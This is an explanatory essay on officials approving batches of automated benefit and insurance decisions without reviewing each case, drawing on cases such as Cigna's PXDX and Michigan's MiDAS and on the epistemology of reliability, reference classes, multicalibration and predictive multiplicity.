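# Relying on AI decisions that no one has checked individually

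## What does a person approve when signing off AI decisions in bulk?

Automated decision-making means using software to reach or prepare decisions, such as whether a household still qualifies for a benefit, whether an insurer pays for a blood test, or which tax returns to examine more closely. For a long time, most such software followed rules that people had written. Many newer tools are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Organisations often keep a person formally in charge of the result, but that person cannot read every decision when there are tens of thousands a month. They instead give bulk sign-off, a single approval covering many decisions that they have not examined individually.

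A benefits office might use a machine-learning system to help decide whether to renew people's benefits. Each month the system processes the forms, payslips and bank statements in 50,000 files and proposes a decision on each. In an ordinary month it proposes renewing 46,000 claims unchanged, changing the amount of 2,500 and stopping 1,500. One official sees these totals and the system's latest test result, then approves the whole batch, and the letters go out. In that test, the system got 100 decisions wrong out of 5,000 old files for which experienced caseworkers had already agreed the right answer. If it still performs as it did in the test, about 1,000 of the letters contain a wrong decision, and nobody knows which ones.

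ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reviewed internal records of the health insurer Cigna. According to those records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and one medical director denied about 60,000 in a single month. Software called PXDX compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it, and the doctors signed the mismatches in batches. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". A later statement, carried in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, describes PXDX as a simple process "not powered by AI or an algorithm". A fixed matching list is not a learned system, so the case is little evidence of how well AI decides. It is relevant here because the doctors signed off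 denials in bulk.

### Four places for a person in the process

The benefits office could handle AI decisions in four ways. In case review, a person who can change the decision examines each one along with its evidence, and someone reads every letter before it goes out.

Review of flagged cases sends only some files to a reader, usually those that a score marks as doubtful or risky. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is trying out a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, while staff take every decision on the claims picked, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The flag then determines which files a person reads. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had eight set-ups of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. A rule referring every answer with a score below 0.99 to a human would have flagged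 0.9 per cent of answers under one set-up and 41 per cent under another. In the benefits office, that would mean 450 files a month under the first and 20,500 under the second. Some of the spread may come from how the experiment extracted the scores, but an office would often inherit that choice from its supplier. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a paper on automated job interviews, points out that deferring a case is not enough for oversight, because somebody also has to obtain more evidence, take responsibility for the reassessment and let people challenge it.

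When bulk sign-off is supported by sampling, the official approves the whole batch and staff re-decide a random selection, say 400 files. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, recommends sampling from all outputs regardless of their scores, because the sample can catch kinds of failure that the scores miss. Sampling measures the error rate, but it catches very few of the individual errors. At an error rate of 2 per cent in a batch of 50,000, the 400 files would contain about eight wrong decisions, and the other 992 or so would still go out.

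Under full automation, the letters go out without anyone's approval once the system has finished. People may still inspect the results every quarter and correct the system. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) calls this "asynchronous" oversight because people can intervene only after the decision has been made.

The phrase "human in the loop" blurs these differences. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, reserve it for a person whose contribution the process needs before it can produce any output. A person "on the loop" stands outside a process that runs by default, and can prevent, change or override its result. By this definition, the benefits official is in the loop for all 50,000 decisions, because none takes effect without the official's click. If the office set the system to send the batch on the last day of the month unless someone stopped it,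 the official would be on the loop but would know just as much about each file as before. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, propose dropping the loop terms for deployed decision systems and asking instead what people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect.

Baum and Laux observe that a watcher who deliberately does nothing may still contribute something, provided that the watcher would have stopped a defective output. The official can meet that condition for the batch as a whole. If stops jumped from 1,500 to 9,000, the official would see it and hold the letters. Amanda Renteria, who runs the technology non-profit Code for America, told Axios that agencies should watch for such sharp drops in eligibility (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026). But the official would not notice one family whose benefit the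 system wrongly stopped, because a total of 1,501 looks no different from 1,500. The official is therefore approving the batch and the process behind it, in effect judging that the process is good enough for its results to stand. That judgment rests on system-level evidence, meaning evidence about how a system performs over many cases, such as tests, audited samples and error logs.

### Why not check every case?

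The monthly batch is too large for one official to check every case. At ten minutes a file, reviewing it would take about 8,300 hours, the full working time of some 56 people. One official with 150 hours would have under eleven seconds per file. Real caseloads are also growing. KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* explains that, under a US law of 2025, most patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, will have to renew twice a year instead of once. In Michigan, the health department's chief operating officer told state senators that in three months an AI tool had read 17,500 food-assistance cases before payment, far more than a person or a team could manage in a year, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

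A separate difficulty is that a reviewer may have both the file and the answer and still be unable to follow how the software got from one to the other. The lawyer Kevin De Liban, who sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. Some of this opacity comes from secrecy, since developers often treat a product's workings as proprietary. Publishing everything about a learned system might still not be enough, because there may be no written rule to compare the decision with. The reviewer can redo the case from the beginning, which takes as long as deciding it without the software, but cannot simply check the reasoning.

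Some answers are beyond the reviewer's competence. For example, a benefits system might work out a market trader's income from two years of irregular bank entries and letters in a language that the official does not read. The official could not tell whether the answer was right, even with unlimited time. More staff would solve the problem of volume, and a simpler system might reduce opacity, but neither would help here. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, therefore treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. A reviewer who catches one error in ten is a weak safeguard, even if the procedure looks conscientious.

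### The argument for approving the batch

If the official cannot check the cases, the justification has to come from elsewhere. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The system was reliable when the office tested it.
2. The system now running is relevantly the same as the one the office tested.
3. Today's cases resemble the cases in the test.
4. The errors that remain are tolerable.
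5. The office can find wrong decisions and put them right.

Therefore the official may approve the batch without reading the files. Premises 1 to 3 together imply that the test result applies to this month's letters, and premises 4 and 5 imply that this result is acceptable. The argument fails if any premise fails, so each needs its own evidence.

Measuring a system's reliability at the time of testing requires an error rate and a reference standard. The error rate is the share of decisions in a stated population that are wrong by a stated standard. The reference standard is the answer used to judge whether a decision is right, often an expert's own decision. In the benefits office it was the caseworkers' agreed answer, so if the caseworkers misread a rule, a system that copied their mistake would still get a perfect score. A system's baseline is its last full test, which later reliance depends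 on. Some systems may not have one. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes US states spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan applications to SNAP, the food-assistance programme. Michigan reported that its tool had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors in about 1,500 case reads. That figure doesn't show how often the tool questioned a correct payment or how many wrong ones it passed, and the American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has asked the state for evidence that the tool works properly.

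An approved system may not stay the same, because software changes, sometimes at the supplier's initiative and without the customer noticing. The usual protection is change control, a set of procedures that keep any alteration out of a live system until staff have recorded, tested and approved it. A large enough change calls for re-certification, which is renewed testing and approval after a change, a fault or a set period. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists re-certification, retraining and withdrawal of approval among the measures that overseers can impose. Even an unaltered system may answer the same question differently. When Yorke ran one set-up five times without altering anything, 5.4 per cent of the questions received a different label at least once. "The same system" therefore has to mean one with the same pattern of behaviour, since some systems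 do not give identical answers every time.

Drift is a change in a model's performance that occurs because the cases or the world have changed while the model has not. In 2027, Medicaid's new work requirements will bring in documents that no file from 2025 contained, so tests on the older files would not show how well a system handles them. Test files can also represent a minority of cases poorly from the start. If the benefits office's 5,000 test files included only a dozen from claimants who wrote in a second language, the overall result would provide almost no evidence of how well the system handles such claimants' files.

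Whether the remaining errors are tolerable is partly a choice about values, which testing cannot settle. US law has set a threshold for SNAP. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that states with payment error rates of 6 per cent or more will, in most cases, eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost of benefits. The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.6 per cent, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*. That rate measures money and combines overpayments and underpayments, so it does not distinguish households that received too much from those that received too little. The benefits office's 2 per cent error rate also combines different kinds of error. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 wrong decisions are among the 1,500 stops. Then one in five people who lose their benefit lose it wrongly, while the official still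 sees an error rate of 2 per cent.

An office can correct a wrong decision only if somebody notices it. If it makes *N* decisions with an error rate of *e*, and finds and reverses a share *c* of the wrong ones, the expected number left standing is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*). Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PXDX denial. If appeals were the office's only means of correction, and 5 per cent of its wrong decisions were appealed successfully, 950 of the 1,000 wrong decisions would remain. An official who took the 50 successful appeals for all the errors would put the error rate at 0.1 per cent, a twentieth of the true figure. People who receive too much have little reason to complain, so those errors surface only if somebody audits the decisions. A reversal can also come too late. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system, MiDAS, sent fraud notices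 to tens of thousands of residents, more than 1,000 of whom declared bankruptcy, Michigan Public reports. In 2024 the state completed a $20 million settlement over 3,000 wrongful accusations.

### Three questions behind one signature

Discussions of bulk sign-off often conflate three questions: whether the output is probably right, whether the official is justified in relying on it, and whether the affected person is treated fairly. Evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

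An output can be right even when nobody has good grounds for relying on it. If the benefits office had bought an excellent system and never tested it, 98 per cent of the letters might be correct, but the official would still have approved them without evidence that the system was reliable. Conversely, after careful testing and a clean audit, the official may be fully justified in approving a batch that contains a wrong decision about a particular family. Yorke observes that human responsibility for the final decision leaves unanswered the earlier question of what justifies relying on the material the system produced.

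Fair treatment includes giving the claimant reasons, a chance to answer them and someone to appeal to. The office may deny her all of these and still be correct to stop her benefit, or provide them all and still decide wrongly. Her result may also depend on luck, because equally accurate models can give different answers in individual cases (predictive multiplicity). She might lose her benefit under the model the office bought but keep it under another with the same error rate. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, suggests that people misunderstand each other on such points partly because technical teams may judge correctness by performance over a population, while business staff may look at whether individual outcomes cross a threshold.

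The Cigna dispute raises all three questions. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PXDX, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that the company had a right to deny. That defense concerns whether the outputs were right. The policyholders who sued complain that nobody investigated their claims. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that a federal judge, Dale Drozd, let part of their case proceed that year. The health plans required a medical director to determine medical necessity, and Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". His ruling addressed whether the suit could go ahead and did not depend on how many of the denials were correct. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that the parties signed in August dismissed one plaintiff and left two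 others to continue.

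## Can a good track record justify accepting an output nobody has checked?

Few people can check most of what they believe. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, so long as they have good reason to think that an expert has it. A patient who cannot read a scan may rationally accept the radiologist's diagnosis, and would often do worse trying to interpret the scan alone. The benefits official likewise relies on experienced caseworkers for the finding that the system got 100 of 5,000 old files wrong, without having seen how they reached their answers.

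Hardwig assumes that somebody at the end of the chain has the evidence and has reasoned from it. When a learned system proposes a decision about one household, there may be no such person. Alvin Goldman's "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979) offers a different basis for accepting the decision. On his view, known as process reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, quote Goldman's account of reliability as "the tendency of a process to produce beliefs that are true rather than false". In their simplest example, Peter believes that 2 + 2 = 4. His belief is justified because counting small numbers usually gives the right answer, and he does not also have to prove that counting works.

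Philosophers call this an externalist view, because the fact that justifies Peter's belief may be something he is unaware of. Internalists require more of the believer, and the Gifford lecture *Reliabilism* describes internalism as a family of ideas centred on some special access that the knower has. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) illustrates externalism with a thermometer, whose readings people can check from outside.

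Reliability is a tendency, so a track record is only evidence of it. In an example that Durán and Formanek borrow from Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's will be good too, whereas a good espresso that an unreliable machine made by luck does not. A good test score could similarly mislead the benefits office if the supplier had trained the system on the same 5,000 files the office later used to test it. The system could then score 98 per cent on those files and do much worse on new ones.

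### Processes that nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek wrote about computer simulation and started from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements of it that bear on whether its result is justified. Durán and Formanek divide this into two conditions. A person may lack access to the steps, for instance because the computer generates and discards them too fast, or may have access but be unable to survey them, meaning to check them all in a finite time. Someone who understands a processor's basic circuits could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but checking a larger program this way would take too long.

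A process is "essentially" opaque to a person when the person's own nature makes it impossible to know all of its relevant elements. In a passage reproduced in the lecture slides *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*, Humphreys attributes opacity to the need for speed. He says a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough for a human to examine each step. That seems too hopeful for learned systems. A caseworker who followed one step by step would see millions of multiplications and additions, and might find none that corresponded to a benefit rule.

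If a person had to survey every step before believing a result, most results of computational science would be unjustified. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by dropping the requirement. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process. Nobody can establish its reliability by inspecting every step, so they look for it in four sources, most of them outside the program:

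- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the software correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares the results with the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. One team compared two quite different simulations of an epidemic in Italy, giving both the same starting conditions.
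- **A history of successful and unsuccessful use.** Methods that work tend to survive, and programmers learn to avoid those that failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

The office's test on 5,000 files is a form of validation. To test robustness, the office could run a second supplier's system on the same files. Agreement between the two would be weak evidence of reliability if both suppliers had trained on the same caseworkers' past decisions, because both systems might repeat the same mistakes. Durán and Formanek rank verification and validation above expertise, but they offer no way to measure how much each source contributes to reliability.

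### Reliability without transparency

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that most of its outputs are true. The algorithm's makers must also have specified, coded and maintained it using what Durán calls reliability indicators. The definition must apply only to belief that rests on the output alone. Otherwise, a caseworker who read the file and confirmed the answer would lack justification for believing it merely because the software was poor.

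Durán contrasts this with transparency, where a person is justified in accepting an output by seeing how the algorithm got there from the input. One tool, LIME, approximates a complicated model with a simpler one and lists what counted for and against a prediction. For a flu diagnosis, it might show that sneezing and headache counted in favour and the absence of fatigue against. Durán objects that explaining how an output came about does not establish that anyone should believe it.

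Durán's main example is a face classifier built in 2016 by the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang. They trained a neural network to label faces "criminal" or "non-criminal", using more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without criminal convictions. It scored 0.954, which Durán reads as about 95 per cent of faces classified correctly, though strictly the score is the probability that the network ranks a random "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had apparently picked up a real pattern in the pictures. Durán still calls it unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with any established knowledge of these.

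That verdict is hard to reconcile with defining reliability as being right most of the time, but it makes sense if the network was right only about the labels. The labels were based on whether a court had convicted someone or the police wanted him. That is a poor reference standard for whether he has a criminal's face, and the question itself may be meaningless.

Durán therefore groups the indicators into three families. Technical performance includes accuracy, the handling of errors and tolerance of changed conditions. Scientific practice concerns whether the system's categories match what specialists in the field know, a test the face classifier fails. Social scrutiny includes replication, debate and the acceptance or rejection of outputs by the communities that use them. He argues that technical performance is necessary but not enough, and that even technical performance and good scientific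 practice together may not be enough. For example, a model for predicting pneumonia risk rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically accurate, but the model's data reflected the different care that patients had actually received, while physicians wanted to know how patients would do if all received the same care. The model's output could therefore mislead a hospital deciding whom to admit.

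In the published version, *Beyond Transparency* (2026), Durán refers to a reliable "algorithmic system" instead of a reliable algorithm, to include the practices around the software. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) go further and assess the person and the AI together. They ask when a third party, such as a patient or a regulator, may accept what the pair produces. Indicators of reliability include staff training, incident reports, audits of systematic errors and control over updates.

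### The clairvoyant and the audit

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour challenged reliabilism with the case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance, or for or against his having it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour held that this belief is not justified, because from Norman's own perspective it is no better than a hunch. Process reliabilism in its simplest form implies that the belief is justified, because a reliable process produced it. An official who approves letters from an excellent system that nobody has ever tested is in Norman's position.

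Durán and Formanek accept part of this criticism. A researcher can know something by relying on a reliable simulation, without first proving the simulation reliable. But anyone who claims that the simulation or the method of verifying it is reliable must give reasons. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, call the resulting view a hybrid, since it requires the process to be reliable and a responsible person to be able to say why it is. They think the second requirement makes sense only if the theory is meant to guide people who have to defend their trust in public.

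An audit can answer BonJour's objection without making the system transparent, because it can give the official a reason to believe the system is reliable. If staff re-decide 400 random files from this month's batch and find that the system got eight wrong, the official doesn't have to rely on a supplier's brochure or a feeling. A claimant's lawyer can ask how the staff chose the files, who re-decided them and by what standard, and another team can repeat the work. Similarly, if Norman wrote down 400 of his visions before anyone knew the facts, and somebody else found 392 of them correct, he would have a reason to trust his clairvoyance that he could show to others, even though he still wouldn't know how it works.

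Relying on auditors leaves a regress, because someone may ask why the auditors are reliable. Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation that needs a random number generator. If the generator is faulty, so are the results, so the researcher needs grounds for trusting it too. They admit they cannot say where the chain ends. In practice it stops, for a time, at people and methods that others know how to challenge, which an untested system does not provide.

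Most officials could not judge an audit's methods themselves, and claimants are usually even less able to. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that lay users need certifiers, meaning institutions that assess systems against recognised standards and are themselves open to scrutiny. Lay users would then depend on experts, as Hardwig describes, but the experts would vouch for the system's performance rather than the reasoning behind each answer.

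Schmidt and Blatt also object to treating reliability as a property of the computation alone, because a belief also depends on how the person reads the output. They describe a robot whose screen displays "door, 100%". A developer who knows the limits of object recognition treats this cautiously, while a novice concludes beyond doubt that there is a door. The same output is therefore part of a reliable process for the developer and an unreliable one for the novice. An official who reads "98 per cent accurate" as "these letters are right" makes the novice's mistake.

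They also ask how reliable is reliable enough, since "most of the time" could mean 51 per cent. They argue that the threshold should rise with the stakes, and illustrate this with a well-known puzzle. A driver with a cheque to deposit sees a long queue at the bank on Friday and remembers that it opens on Saturdays. If she would face only a small fine for depositing it late, many people would say she knows the bank will be open. If a late deposit would be disastrous, they would say she ought to check the hours first, although her evidence is the same. Some philosophers reply that the stakes affect what she should do, not what she knows. This dispute matters little for bulk sign-off, because the official has to decide whether to send the letters, and on either view stopping a family's benefit requires a better track record than renewing it.

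### An instrument or a witness?

A learned system's outputs, such as "this household no longer qualifies", look like testimony. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, treats them as testimony and sees no fundamental difference from other sources of belief. There are practical differences, however. A caseworker who gives the same answer can usually say which payslip settled it, and can change her mind when someone points out a mistake. Her colleagues can hold her responsible. She can also lie, so accepting her word means relying on her honesty as well as her competence.

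Trust in an instrument depends on its design, calibration and known limits. Durán compares his indicators to what makes a microscope trustworthy: the laws of optics used in building it, the observer's knowledge, and a community able to accept or reject what the observer reports. Users can also calibrate a learned system against known answers, but they often have no equivalent of the laws of optics to help them predict where it will stop working. Buijsman cites an experiment in which a vision model recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97 per cent of possible poses. For example, it labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. Users had nothing like the printed scale on a thermometer to warn them of such errors.

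Treating the system as an instrument also leaves open what to do when it disagrees with an expert. If a caseworker reads a file and would renew a claim that the system would stop, reliabilism suggests following whichever of the two is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) finds this insufficient for now, since most experts do not go so far as to call machine-learning systems outright superior to human specialists. Even if one were clearly more reliable overall, the other might be more reliable on the kind of file in dispute.

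Bulk sign-off combines the two kinds of trust. The official relies on the system much as they would on an instrument. They also rely on the auditors' report as testimony from people who can explain their conclusions, even if the system cannot.

### Are the indicators only proxies?

A system could have certificates, expert approval and a clean history, all signs of reliability, and still perform badly. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, questions how such signs come to confer reliability. He also argues that an artefact's inner workings are indispensable to its reliability, and that opacity about errors is a separate problem. Schmidt and Blatt take up his point that one needs some knowledge of the inner workings to see where errors might come from. They want developers to give certifiers a "construction model", a document that lists the main components, how they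 interact, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. This restores some of the transparency that computational reliabilism was meant to make unnecessary, though far less than a full account of every step would.

Ferrario and colleagues concede that an indicator of reliability can mislead. One of their indicators is complementarity, which means that a person and an AI together outperform either alone. If caseworkers got 40 per cent of files wrong, the system 35 per cent and the two together 30 per cent, they would meet this test, but the error rate would still be too high for any office to send out the letters. The overall gain could also hide worse results for some groups. The paper therefore treats complementarity as evidence of reliability, not as reliability itself.

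The same answer applies to the other indicators, provided the office does not weight them equally, because an audit of current decisions measures something close to the reliability in question, while a supplier's reputation is only indirect evidence of it. Durán does not settle how to rank and weigh the indicators when they conflict. He also warns that developers can manufacture high accuracy fairly easily through their choice of data and settings, so even a direct measurement is stronger evidence when someone other than the supplier picks the files.

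Humphreys raised a related worry about errors that are too rare to affect the statistics but serious when they happen. A system that wrongly stopped one dialysis patient's benefit each month would still have a very low error rate. In a separate reply, Durán sets out conditions intended to prevent such errors. A random sample of 400 from 50,000 files would miss a single wrongly stopped benefit 99.2 per cent of the time, so an office worried about such errors has to look for them deliberately.

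### Which process is the reliable one?

A reliabilist must say which process produced a belief, but every belief results from many processes at once. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The letter stopping one family's benefit comes from the supplier's model, from the version installed in March, from that version when it stops benefits, and from that version when it stops benefits for market traders with irregular income. These processes may have very different records. If one in five decisions to stop a benefit is wrong, as supposed earlier, the letter comes from a process that is right 98 per cent of the time and also from one that is right 80 per cent of the time.

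The narrowest description doesn't help, because "this version on this family's file this month" covers a single decision. The process is then 100 per cent reliable if that decision is right and completely unreliable if it is wrong, and the official was trying to find out which. The broadest description fails too. Buijsman points out that practically every machine-learning system is unreliable over all possible inputs, which for a vision model include images of pure static. Yet he thinks people can plainly get justified beliefs from these systems in the circumstances where they normally use them.

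Buijsman finds that the leading theories do not pick out a suitably narrow process. One classifies a process by the evidence on which the believer relies. For someone who accepts whatever the system produces, that evidence is always that the system gave this answer, so easy and hard files count as the same process. Another theory uses people's ordinary description of the process, and they would just say that she believes it because the AI says so. Buijsman's own proposal keeps the broad process but measures its reliability over a smaller range of cases, limited by the content of the belief and by how closely other inputs resemble the actual one. For the family's letter, that range is stops involving households with similar files.

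This is a sensible instruction for an auditor, but somebody still has to decide which cases count as similar. Buijsman's own evidence shows how hard that can be, since small changes to a picture of a yellow bus led one model to label it an ostrich. Two files that look alike to a caseworker may differ in a detail that affects the system's output. Ferrario and colleagues partly settle this by tying each claim of reliability to a fixed task, a fixed AI and a fixed way of using it. That excludes a record from an earlier version or another office, but it leaves open how finely to divide the cases within one task.

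A system's good track record in one country may not hold in another. Durán discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as a success in the American market, but notes reports that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best judgement. Some of the mismatch may reflect different medical practice rather than error, but a Danish hospital still could not rely on the American record.

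An audit has the same problem. The 400 files that answered BonJour's objection would contain only about 12 stops, perhaps two or three of them wrong, and quite possibly no market traders. They give the official reason to believe that about 98 per cent of the batch is right, but very little evidence about the stops. The office can draw separate samples of stops and of traders, but it has to choose those groups itself, because the overall error rate doesn't show which divisions matter. Even with a good record for the right group, it remains an open question whether such a figure is enough to decide one person's case.

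## Does average accuracy say enough about one person's case?

Suppose the benefits office buys a better system, and its error rate halves from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A batch of 50,000 decisions now contains 500 wrong ones. In that batch, 1,000 decisions concern market traders with irregular income, and 300 of these are wrong, an error rate of 30 per cent. Of the other 49,000 decisions, 200 are wrong, or about 0.4 per cent. An official who reads "99 per cent accurate" in the test report cannot tell from that figure that the two rates differ.

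An overall error rate is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by size, so a small group can have a high error rate without affecting the overall rate much. If a group makes up a share *w* of the batch and the overall error rate is *e*, the group's own rate can be as high as *e*/*w*. The traders are 2 per cent of the batch, so half their files could contain errors even if the overall rate were 1 per cent. At that overall rate, every decision could be wrong in a group of 500 people.

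The office could measure the traders separately, but 30 per cent is an average too. Perhaps half of the traders keep full accounts, and the system gets 25 of their 500 decisions wrong. The other half deal mainly in cash, and the system gets 275 of their 500 wrong. A cash trader then belongs to three groups with different error rates: 55 per cent for cash traders, 30 per cent for all traders and 1 per cent for all claimants.

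### Which group counts?

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that every individual belongs to indefinitely many classes, which can have different frequencies. Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His advice works for cash traders, because they are a subset of traders. It is less helpful for a cash trader who has also claimed for ten years without any change in her circumstances. If the system gets only 0.2 per cent of such long-standing claims wrong, she belongs to two classes with error rates of 55 per cent and 0.2 per cent, and neither class contains the other. The batch may include only four people who belong to both, too few for a reliable rate.

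In "On Individual Risk" (2017), the statistician Philip Dawid examined what such a figure could mean for one person. He reviewed several interpretations of probability and still found individual risk "subtle and elusive". One approach, which he calls "group to individual", applies a group's frequencies to its members, so someone has to choose the group. The opposite approach starts from probabilities for individuals and works out what should happen in groups. That avoids the choice, but nobody can observe an individual's probability. If the office puts the chance of an error in the trader's file at 55 per cent, neither a right decision nor a wrong one would refute that estimate. Only a long series of such estimates can be compared with results.

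When the official signs, the decision about the trader is already right or wrong, so a percentage can only describe the official's information about it. If the official knows only that a file belongs to the batch, the average of 1 per cent is the best estimate available for that file. It is no longer a sensible estimate once the official knows that the file is a trader's. The office holds the files and can easily find out who the traders are, so it can hardly defend using the average by saying that the official has not looked.

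### Calibration in many groups at once

Suppose the system gives each file a probability that the household no longer qualifies. Its scores are calibrated if, among files scored at 10 per cent, about 10 per cent of households no longer qualify. Calibrated scores can still mislead about particular groups. Of 1,000 files scored at 10 per cent, 100 might belong to traders, 30 of whom no longer qualify, and 900 to other people, 70 of whom no longer qualify. The total is 100 in 1,000, as predicted, but the score is far too low for traders and slightly too high for everyone else. A technique called multicalibration tries to make the probabilities accurate in many groups at the same time.

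Multicalibration requires the scores to be right, within a stated tolerance, for every group in a chosen collection, including groups that overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proved that this is possible for any collection of large groups, with a predictor only slightly more complex than the description of the groups. The method is to find a group and a score where the predictions are off, correct them, and search again. Each correction reduces the overall error, so the process ends. The office could include both cash traders and long-standing claimants in the collection, so it would not have to choose between them.

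The trader would still get only a better average. The guarantee covers large groups, not individuals, because small groups provide too few cases to measure accuracy. Somebody also has to choose the groups, or the rules that generate them, and no rule can pick out cash traders if nothing in the files distinguishes them.

Two multicalibrated systems could still give the trader different scores. Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein showed in "Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts" (2022) that such conflicts cannot stay widespread if people are willing to test them. When two models disagree substantially about many people, those people form a group, and data on their cases will show that at least one model is wrong about them. If the models disagree only about one trader, the office has no such group to test them on.

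### Equally accurate models, different answers

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), Charles Marx, Flavio du Pin Calmon and Berk Ustun proposed two measures of how much similarly accurate models disagree about individual cases. Both compare one model with every competitor whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of its own. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single competitor disagrees with the first model. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competitor disagrees with it. Suppose there are ten cases and two competitors, one of which disagrees with the first model on cases 1 and 2, and the other on cases 3 and 4. The discrepancy is 20 per cent, because switching to either competitor would change two answers. The ambiguity is 40 per cent, because four people's answers depend on the choice of model.

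*Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) summarises a test that used data about defendants from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. In that test, a model only 1 per cent less accurate than the original could disagree with it on more than 17 per cent of predictions, and 44 per cent of predictions depended on which model someone chose.

Reoffending is hard to predict, so systems that predict it can often disagree. Where each case has one right answer, two systems can disagree only if at least one is wrong. If each gets 1 per cent of cases wrong, they can disagree on at most 2 per cent, or 1,000 of the office's letters. High accuracy therefore limits multiplicity, but limits it least for the people whose cases the systems get wrong most often. Two systems that each get 30 per cent of traders' files wrong could disagree on up to 60 per cent of them.

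Two models can make the same yes-or-no predictions but give one person very different risk estimates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes a case where the estimates were 9.3 per cent and 40.0 per cent. If an office sent every file above 30 per cent to a caseworker, that person would get a case review under one model but not the other.

### Eight ways to set up one model

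Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions shows that small changes to an AI model's set-up can alter individual answers. Eight GPT-4o set-ups each sorted 1,200 questions, which MPs had put to the Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008, into 21 policy topics. The set-ups differed in details such as whether the instructions included worked examples, asked for reasoning before the answer or mentioned the historical period. Their answers were judged against the topics that human coders had given the questions for the Comparative Agendas Project, a research dataset.

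Accuracy ranged from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. An organisation choosing by accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one set-up to another. Yet of the 1,199 questions for which Yorke had all eight labels, 291 (24.3 per cent) received different labels. The first and last rows of this table follow by subtraction from Yorke's figures:

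| Labels from the eight set-ups | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All agree and match the human coding | 717 | 59.8% |
| All agree but contradict the human coding | 191 | 15.9% |
| Labels differ, and some match the human coding | 215 | 17.9% |
| Labels differ, and none matches | 76 | 6.3% |

If these had been benefit claims, 215 people would have had the right decision under one set-up and the wrong one under another, with no meaningful difference in accuracy to justify choosing one over the other. The UK and EU policy documents that Yorke also studied do not consistently call for organisations to report such conflicts.

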